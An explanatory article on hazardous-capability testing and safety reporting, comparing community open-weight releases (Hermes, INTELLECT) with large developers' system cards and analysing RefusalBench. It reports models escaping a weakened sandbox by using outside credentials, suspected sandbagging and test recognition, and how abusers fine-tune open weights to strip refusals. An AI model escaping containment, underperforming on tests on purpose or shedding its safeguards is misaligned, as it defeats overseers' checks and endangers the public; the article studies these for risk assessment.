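# Hazardous-capability testing and safety documentation in community open-model releases

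## What hazardous-capability testing is, and who makes community releases

Hazardous-capability testing measures whether an AI model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or mount a cyberattack, or could itself act autonomously in dangerous ways. The largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests and publish results with their major models. Smaller groups also publish language models, and many of them put the weights online. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, run it on their own machines and alter it.

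A community release is an open-weight model from a small company, a non-profit, a university group or a volunteer collective. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also has open weights, but it is not a community release because it comes from one of the largest developers. People disagree about whether community groups should test for hazards, partly because they lump together tests that measure quite different things.

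### What the tests measure

In biology and chemistry, testers often begin with a proxy benchmark, a set of exam questions that cover related but less sensitive knowledge, because nobody wants to publish questions whose answers would help to build a weapon. One question might ask why a yeast culture stopped growing after a technician stored it at the wrong temperature. A model that answers hundreds of these as well as a trained biologist probably also has more hazardous knowledge, but the score is only indirect evidence of that.

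Cyber tests can be more direct, because a tester can build a safe target. In a typical exercise, the tester hides a short string of text on an isolated practice computer with a deliberate flaw and gives the model a command line. The model passes if it finds the string.

Autonomy tests measure what a model can do over a long stretch without human help. The concern is that a model could acquire money or computing power, copy itself or evade control. The test task can be ordinary. For example, a tester might give the model a computer, a small budget and instructions to build a website showing the weather in three cities, then record how far it gets before it needs help.

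Scores in all three domains depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers can write better instructions, allow more attempts, add tools or train the model a little on similar tasks. If they make little effort, a low score can reflect poor elicitation as much as the model's limits.

Even a well-elicited score shows what a model can do alone, not how much it would help a person. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the means they already have, such as a search engine and a textbook. A researcher could estimate it by giving two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task and letting only one group use the model. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other models and existing tools already make possible. A model could give a novice a great deal of uplift over a textbook and still add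 almost no marginal risk if an equally able model has been available for download for a year. Much of the argument over community releases depends on the difference between uplift and marginal risk.

### Ability and willingness

Hazard tests measure what a model can do, whereas refusal tests measure its willingness to comply by recording how often it declines requests, usually harmful ones. A model that declines a question about a toxin may still be able to answer it, and a tiny model that declines nothing may have no useful answer to give. A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

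Research on training data points to the same distinction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make models safer by filtering their training data. Removing material on entire scientific fields can limit a model's knowledge in a lasting way. Filtering aimed at habits, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not have the same lasting effect. The evidence on knowledge is mixed, though, since one team found its filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

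Refusals matter less once a model's weights are public because users can tamper with the model, changing it, for instance by further training, so that its safeguards or limits no longer hold. Casper and colleagues report that people have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can hope only to make this laborious. Users can also switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and the publisher cannot recall copies already downloaded. In a tampering evaluation, the tester removes the refusals as such a user might, perhaps trains the model on relevant text, and then runs the hazard tests again. The second score is a better guide to the capabilities a determined downloader would have.

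Red-teaming is looser than any of these. People or programs try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, before or after release, with trick prompts, role-play or persistence. This can reveal failures that no fixed question set anticipates, but a red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or expertise. A misuse analysis is a written account of who might abuse the model, how they would do it, and what follows for the release. It involves no experiment, but a good one can justify skipping a test, for example by arguing that a small model trained on children's stories would not help a poisoner.

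### The documents

When publishers report all this, they use three sorts of document. The shortest is the model card, which accompanies a model and describes its training, uses, results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a card of one to two pages for every released model, much like the datasheet that electronics makers supply with a component. Mitchell and her colleagues were mainly concerned about uneven performance across groups, so they wanted cards to break results down by group and by combinations of groups. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

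The proposal has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the developer also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. No section specifically covers deliberate abuse by a capable adversary, which is unsurprising given that the two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. A developer who wants to report a biological test today has to put it under ethical considerations or add a heading, which the proposal allows.

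Later standards put only light pressure on developers to document risks. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how completely developers open up their models, includes risks and mitigations among the things a card should cover, but its firm requirement is that the card have an open licence. OSAI Index's *DeepHermes*, an entry on a Nous Research model in an index of open models, assesses whether a card gives insight into architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, which a developer could provide without mentioning misuse.

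In practice, developers document less than the standards call for. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, collected data on 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of June 2024. Among the models fit for use, about 15.9% had developer documentation of evaluation and 2.2% had documentation of risks. In an analysis of 7,903 models that controlled for other differences, developers who documented one were much more likely to document the other. Among 789 entrants to the site's best-known leaderboard, however, higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating cards automatically. These figures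 cover many hobby projects, and "risk" in them mostly means bias and technical limits. They show that documentation is generally sparse, but they are weak evidence of what a funded company writes when it launches its main model.

The technical report is a longer paper on how the developers built the model, often posted without peer review. Community groups tend to devote most of it to engineering. The system card is the long safety report that large developers publish with a major model; OpenAI attached one to its GPT-4 report in March 2023. It usually covers the filters, usage rules and monitoring around the model as well as the model itself. Community releases have no counterpart to the material on filters, rules and monitoring, because their publishers control none of these after the download. A hazard result could appear in any of these documents, so a reader who opens only the model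 card may miss it.

### The groups

Nous Research began in 2022 as a circle of researchers who met on Discord and Twitter, and became a formal organisation the following year, according to PrivacyTools' *Nous Research*, a mirror of the Wikipedia article. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had raised $50 million, almost all of it from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm, on top of about $20 million raised earlier. Its language models are called Hermes, and it also makes Hermes Agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a server. An earlier version of its website described its mission as spreading open-source language models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". This position on access likely affects how the group regards refusals.

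Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, rents out computing power, sells tools for training models, and publishes its own models under the name INTELLECT. It raised $130 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Axios (2026). In its announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, the company claims more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. It also calls itself "a small team", though it is small mainly in comparison with OpenAI or Google.

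EleutherAI is the closest of the three to a volunteer collective. It started in 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and became a non-profit research institute in 2023. Its models include GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia series, which it designed for studying how language models learn. It also published the Pile, a large collection of training text, and benchmarking software that many other developers use.

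### How they make models

Some of these models are pretrained from scratch, meaning that developers take a network with random weights and train it to predict the next token, or fragment of text, over an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had little or no instruction in how to behave. EleutherAI built its main models this way. Prime Intellect did the same with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). A group that pretrains a model chooses the text, so it can decide what to leave out.

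Most of the groups' recent flagship models are derivative models, made by taking a base model that someone else has published and training it further. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says that Hermes 4.3, the newest Hermes model on the group's release list, started from Seed-OSS-36B-Base, by the Chinese company ByteDance. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* describes a 106-billion-parameter model built from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Prime Intellect trained it first on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. The work took two months on 512 graphics processors (GPUs). Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so most of a derivative model's knowledge of biology probably comes from the original developer's training. Further training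 can still change how well the model uses that knowledge and improve skills such as coding.

A third method is to spread training across many sites, and groups can combine it with either of the others. Large training runs normally need thousands of processors in one building with very fast connections. For INTELLECT-1, 30 providers lent machines in five countries on three continents, up to 112 GPUs at a time. Each site trained its own copy of the model for about 38 minutes. The sites then took one to seven minutes to average their changes over the internet, and applied the average to the shared model before starting again. By exchanging updates rarely and in compressed form, Jaghouar and colleagues cut traffic 400-fold compared with ordinary methods. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning on a model of 32 billion parameters, over a network that anyone could join.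 Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once centrally and once across 24 nodes on its own network, Psyche, and reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of follow-up tasks.

Decentralised training does not by itself make a model a community release. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies Meta's Llama 3 as decentralised training within one organisation and INTELLECT-1 as the community-driven kind. Decentralised training also does not prevent testing, because it still produces one set of weights, which whoever publishes it can test like any other.

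### Eight questions for every document

To compare a two-page card with a system card of a hundred pages or more, it helps to put the same questions to both. Does the publisher report:

1. a biological or chemical test, including a proxy benchmark;
2. a cyber test;
3. an autonomy test, as distinct from an ordinary benchmark of coding or tool use;
4. red-teaming, by its own staff or outsiders;
5. a misuse analysis, beyond a line asking users to behave responsibly;
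6. a refusal test;
7. a tampering evaluation;
8. the base model's own results on hazard tests, if the release is a derivative model?

A group gets credit on the last question if it openly relies on someone else's testing. The question does not apply to a model pretrained from scratch.

An answer of "not reported" requires reading the whole document, including the appendices, and applies only to that document. It does not mean "not done", because a team may run a test and leave it out if the result was uninteresting, the write-up was late, or the details could help an attacker. A reader who finds no cyber test in a model card would have to ask the developers whether they ran one.

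## What system cards from the largest developers report

Two system cards show how much a large developer can report about hazards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the powerful Astra and the lighter Sol, on 17 November. People outside the companies cannot download these models and can use them only through the companies' own apps and servers, where the companies can monitor requests and block some of them.

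Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July model that Opus 5.5 upgraded, has more than 190 pages, about 80 of which cover weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the risk that the model itself misbehaves. Google divides its material between a model card and a separate safety report. For Gemini 4 Argon, the blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in the card and 217 in the report (*Gemini 4 Argon*).

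### From a score to a decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds in advance for the levels of ability that would worry each company. Staff test each new model, judge whether it has reached a threshold, and choose protections to match. Reaching a threshold does not usually stop a release. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at its Critical level for cyber and released them with tighter restrictions on what they will help with.

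Anthropic bases its judgement on automated tests, uplift trials, red-teaming by outside experts and assessments by other organisations. It ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself. It allows itself to skip uplift trials, which take a lot of work, when a model does not advance the frontier, because the result would probably not change the risk assessment. A community group whose model is well behind the frontier could make a similar argument, as long as it named the stronger models.

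The protections are harder for community developers to copy. For models that might help with known weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers that check requests in real time, controls on who gets exemptions, a bug bounty, rapid responses to new ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. Nearly all of these depend on the company running the model itself, so a group that publishes its weights has to base its release decision almost entirely on the capability results.

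### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team could take one from design to use without recruiting such a specialist.

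Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It does not claim to have clearly measured CB-1, and says in the Opus 5 card that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes, so it assumes so to be safe. For CB-2, it compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on similar models.

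Some of the CB-2 tests involve ordinary research skills. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on designing RNA sequences and on predicting how well variants of AAV, a virus used to deliver genes in gene therapy, would package DNA. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat the earlier Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this area.

Tests with people give a better idea of uplift. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which specialists used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. According to extracts in thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would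 have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic noted persistent failures of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. It kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. The time savings are people's estimates, and comparison with a second group working without the model would have given a direct measure of uplift.

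OpenAI places both GPT-6.2 models at its High level for biology and chemistry, one step below Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the newer tests. In Bio-Probe, the model reads a hypothesis and the details of an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not recall the answers. EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new computational methods in biology, scoring accuracy and novelty separately. In a third test, run by the outside firm Sequitur Research, the model planned changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench as exploratory, and neither has an obvious score at which a model becomes dangerous.

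Outside testers disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sequitur found large gains, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI's own High-level tests showed a slight decline. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back (sandbagging). That is possible, since OpenAI reports more signs of test recognition than in the previous model, but the testers also measured different things, which could explain much of the disagreement.

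SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one version with OpenAI's external biological classifiers switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full public set. The early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused all of them. Testing only the public product would therefore have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

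SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before release. That was enough time to find and fix a fault but not to run a laboratory study with volunteers.

### Cyber

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, defines the Critical level in cyber. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise its own attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

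One of OpenAI's tests used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that allowed a malicious app to read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model broke into a fully protected target, however, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

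Test results differ on how much the model improved on GPT-6 Astra. The browser test suggests a large improvement, but thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing none. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions anyway, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research. It had already restricted the riskiest uses of GPT-6 Astra when it opened advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.

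The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a more realistic test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the result shows what they can do once inside a network rather than whether they can break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI tested the models without the public guardrails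 and regards the results as a minimum.

Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations and an AISI exercise for Opus 5. It found that the model had improved at spotting flaws but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but temporarily made its filters stricter, which blocked more harmless requests. In Anthropic's test of whether models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

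### Autonomy

In this domain the companies now concentrate on whether a model can speed up AI research. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 include finding the cause of failed experiments from code and logs, writing faster programs for the company's own chips, shortening the training time of a small language model, and improving an existing model within a fixed budget. OpenAI judged that Astra reached its High threshold for self-improvement and Sol did not. Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at that level. The company responded mainly by protecting itself, improving the isolation of its research environments and building a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

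Anthropic assesses whether a model can replace its researchers or speed up development. It found that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It said outside testing was consistent with this.

Anthropic also tested how Mythos 5.2 behaves in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. The test covered more than 1,800 scenarios, and the model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate reflects less willingness to escape, not less ability, so it would offer little protection if anyone could download the model.

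### The eight questions

The two cards, read with the outside testers' reports, give these answers.

| Question | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological or chemical test | Yes; treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | Yes; High |
| 2. Cyber test | Yes; at or above Mythos 5.1 on every reported test | Yes; Critical |
| 3. Autonomy test | Yes; far from replacing researchers | Yes; High for self-improvement |
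| 4. Red-teaming | Yes; includes attempts to trick the model with hidden instructions | Yes; resistance to attempts to bypass its rules fell at first |
| 5. Misuse analysis | Yes; thresholds specify the kind of actor and the harm | Yes; separate threat-modelling sections |
| 6. Refusal test | Yes; slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests | Yes; OpenAI adjusted the limits after early results |
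| 7. Tampering evaluation | Nearest counterpart: a version with reduced safety training, tested on influence campaigns | Nearest counterpart: a version without biological safeguards, tested by SecureBio |
| 8. Base model's hazard results | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Question 7 fits closed models poorly because outsiders cannot retrain weights they do not have. Testing a model with its safeguards removed answers part of the question, but it does not show what someone could achieve by training the model further on dangerous material, which is the extra risk of publishing weights.

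### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI faced that extra risk in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model with open weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to find out what a capable abuser could turn the model into, using a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then made it as capable as they could in biology and cyber. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cyber, they trained it in a coding environment on exercises like the hidden-string test on a practice computer.

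They then ran hazard tests on the altered models, other companies' open-weight models and OpenAI's closed models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High level in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reported that its internal safety advisory group had reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

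OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss relied on arguments about both absolute ability and marginal risk. The comparison with o3 showed that the altered model fell short of High, the level OpenAI considered dangerous, and the comparison with other open models showed that withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from attackers. Either argument could fail while the other held. For instance, a model below High could still add something new if every other open model were much weaker.

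The study is only a limited guarantee. OpenAI's researchers had skill and computing power that few abusers could match, so their result is a reasonable upper estimate for 2025. But people can keep altering the same weights for years, with better training methods and tools. The harmful training covered only biology and cyber, and for self-improvement OpenAI relied on tests of the unaltered model. The study's conclusion also depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High, so anyone who doubts that judgement should doubt the conclusion too.

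Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tampering tests before release. Most community releases are much less capable than those frontier models. Still, the tests were so rare that a group that did not run them before publishing its model was following the norm.

### Where the reports fall short

The large developers' documents are detailed but do not always justify their conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued from test results to safety. He mainly objected that the companies usually did not explain why their models' often strong results were evidence of safety, especially in biology and cyber. He also thought that they elicited their models' capabilities poorly and shared too little for outsiders to tell how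 much this mattered.

Some of that criticism has lost its force. In 2025 developers usually claimed that a model was too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI now says that GPT-6.2 Astra is at its Critical level in cyber and justifies the release by pointing to the safeguards, so readers need to know how well those safeguards work. The publisher of a community release, however, can still claim only that the model is too weak to be dangerous or no worse than what is already available, so Stein-Perlman's complaint applies in full.

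It also applies to thresholds that the companies say their models have not crossed. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it over the threshold. He also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model is below the threshold for automated research. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic uses a doubling as its marker, so the estimate is close to or above it. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi thinks the two are reasonably close in ability.

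Developers can also change their thresholds. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic changed CB-2 from significantly helping people who want to make novel weapons to replacing scarce, world-leading expertise, which is harder to reach. Anthropic's policy describes the change as a revision, while the system card describes it as a clarification. A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, but "not crossed" may then mean different things in cards from different months.

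McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard meant to make reports of chemical and biological benchmarks easier to check. It asks developers to explain what a test measures and why it matters to a real threat, how they elicited the model's performance, how people or other baselines did, and how the results led to a decision. Large developers' numbers are often hard to use on the last two points. For example, the 53.5% on the browser test is much higher than GPT-6 Astra's 31.5%, but neither figure shows how a skilled human attacker would do. thezvi often could not interpret the scores in Google's report, and he noticed that Google switched between earlier Gemini models as the comparison so that the new one always came out ahead. STREAM comes with a three-page template, which a small group could fill in for a single proxy benchmark.

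Reports would be more useful if they gave results both with and without safeguards. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so readers have to check each test. SecureBio found that the two results can differ widely, with one model refusing everything as a product but very little without its classifiers. A closed model's results without safeguards are the better comparison for a community release, because anyone who downloads the community model can remove its safeguards.

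Models may recognise that they are being tested, a more recent problem that affects even careful tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it looks for other evidence in training records, internal transcripts and the model's inner workings.

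## What the Hermes and INTELLECT releases report

Nous Research and Prime Intellect publish long technical reports on how they train their models, with much more detail on their methods than the largest developers give. The Hermes 4 report and the main text of the INTELLECT-3 report contain no tests of biological, cyber or autonomy hazards. Nous Research ran a refusal test, but the test gave models credit for answering most of the requests that other developers train their models to decline. Otherwise, both groups measured ordinary skills such as mathematics and programming.

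### The models

Nous Research released Hermes 3 in 2024 and built its largest versions on Meta's Llama 3.1. The company added a 3-billion-parameter version for ordinary computers in December 2024 and released DeepHermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter preview, in February 2025. DeepHermes 3 can either chat normally or work through a problem at length before answering. Nous Research later used it to write some of the training examples for Hermes 4.

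Hermes 4 came out in August 2025 in three sizes. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the 405-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models are built on Llama 3.1, and the 14-billion-parameter model on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. All three can answer directly or write out their reasoning first.

Nous Research considers Hermes 4.3, which has 36 billion parameters, roughly equal to the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4. The release list alongside its *Hermes Agent* also includes two specialist models, one for mathematics and one for competitive programming. Hermes Agent is software that runs a model on the user's server and retains what it learns between tasks. Its abilities depend on its tools and memory as well as the model, so testing the model alone would not fully measure them.

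Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1 from scratch, so any hazard testing had to come from the company or from outsiders. It announced INTELLECT-3, which appears to be the latest model in the series, on 26 November 2025. The company trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster, whereas training for INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 was decentralised.

### Answers to the eight questions

The table's findings apply only to the technical reports for Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3, not to the separate reports for earlier models or the model cards on Hugging Face.

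| Question | Hermes 4 report | INTELLECT-3 report, main text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological or chemical test | Not reported; general science questions only | None; general science questions only |
| 2. Cyber test | Not reported; programming problems only | None; programming problems only |
| 3. Autonomy test | Not reported; some training on tool use | None; agent tasks used in training |
| 4. Red-teaming | Not reported; nearest counterpart: role-play prompts | None |
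| 5. Misuse analysis | Not reported | None |
| 6. Refusal test | Yes; RefusalBench | None |
| 7. Tampering evaluation | Not reported | None |
| 8. Base model's hazard results | Not reported; cites papers on the base models | None; names the base model |

The INTELLECT-3 report has an introduction, sections on infrastructure, training, evaluations, and conclusions and future work, and an appendix on reproducing the evaluations. The table of contents lists no section on safety, risk or misuse. Prime Intellect plans more reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a wider range of training tasks, and agents that can work for longer. The discussion of future work does not mention hazard testing, although the first and last of these plans would make it more relevant.

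Teknium and colleagues include an "Alignment" group in their results, made up of RefusalBench and three other benchmarks that measure how well a model follows precise instructions, how good its chat replies are, and how well it judges other models' answers. They mostly use "alignment" to mean doing what the user asks. They call Hermes 4 "neutrally-aligned" without defining the term. Nous Research's announcement described the models as "unencumbered by censorship", which fits its long-standing position on access.

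The entries for question 8 matter because both models were built from other companies' models. Teknium and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 paper and Alibaba's Qwen3 paper to identify their starting points, but they do not discuss what either company found about hazards. A reader has to look up the original developer's tests and then decide how far they still apply after Nous Research's training.

### How RefusalBench works

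Teknium and colleagues developed RefusalBench, a set of 166 handwritten prompts covering 32 categories of request that the most capable models typically refuse. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each reply from the tested models was a refusal. The published scores are averages over five runs.

A model earns credit for answering in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. A high score therefore means that a model answers most of what other models refuse but still declines requests in those three areas.

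The table shows some of the scores. The last column applies to models that Teknium and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | RefusalBench score | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 | |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.23 | |
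| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 | |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.38 | |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.60 | |

The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1, while Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nous Research built it on, scored 21.7. The further training evidently made the model much more willing to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 5.60, near the low end.

The three reversed categories make the scores harder to interpret than simple percentages of requests answered. If every category had the same number of prompts, a model that refused everything would still score about 9, because it would get full credit in those three, and a model that answered everything would score about 91. gpt-oss-120b scored below 9, so the prompts may not be evenly spread, or the model may have lost credit in the reversed categories. For instance, a sympathetic reply to someone who mentions suicide might be the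 right response but not count as a refusal.

Small differences mean little, since one prompt is worth only 0.6 points. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 17, is about one prompt, while Hermes 4 405B's lead over xAI's Grok 4 is about ten. Teknium and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human readers, which would help show how much the larger gaps mean.

Every model tested in both modes scored higher with reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 rose the most, from 39.9 to 74.3. A tester who used only one mode could get a misleading picture of how often the model refuses.

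### Why a high score says nothing about hazard

RefusalBench checks whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful. A model that confidently gives a useless recipe for a toxin gets the same credit as one that gives a working recipe, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model would help a poisoner.

The smallest of the three Hermes 4 models scored highest on RefusalBench but lowest on tests of knowledge. With reasoning, it answered 5.5% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 25.8% for the largest model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 60.2%, compared with 70.6%. The smallest model also had a different base model, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, which itself scored well above Llama 3.1 405B on RefusalBench, so size alone does not explain why it refuses less often.

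A model that refuses often can still have extensive knowledge. In Prime Intellect's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, slightly ahead of INTELLECT-3 at 74.4%. Hermes 4 refuses much less than gpt-oss, so someone testing it for hazards would have less refusal behavior to train out than OpenAI did.

The report doesn't make clear whether any RefusalBench category covers weapons or hacking, because Teknium and colleagues name only the three reversed categories. They chose the others from requests that leading models typically refuse, which often include weapons and hacking, so some of them probably do cover these topics. If so, a model would earn credit for answering those prompts, since those categories are not reversed. Nous Research published its evaluation samples, so a reader could check the prompts.

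Even a weapons category would be weak evidence of the model's ability, because each category has only about five prompts. A biologist could grade the published replies for accuracy and get a first impression of what the model knows, but a proxy benchmark with hundreds of questions would give a much more reliable estimate.

Press coverage has sometimes treated the score as a measure of quality. VentureBeat reported that Hermes 4 scored highest of all the tested models, at 57.1%, "significantly outperforming" its rivals. That figure is for the largest Hermes 4, and the two smaller versions scored higher. *Hermes 4.3*, an entry in the AI tool directory There's AI For That, credits the later model with "very high helpfulness on RefusalBench". The score measures willingness to answer, which is only one part of being helpful.

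When Nous Research launched Hermes 4.3, it claimed the best RefusalBench result among popular open and closed models and described this as being "helpful and aligned to the user's values". Anthropic reports refusals in the opposite direction, and counted it against Opus 5.5 that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on single harmful requests. Anyone comparing the two companies' figures needs to check whether more or fewer refusals counts as better.

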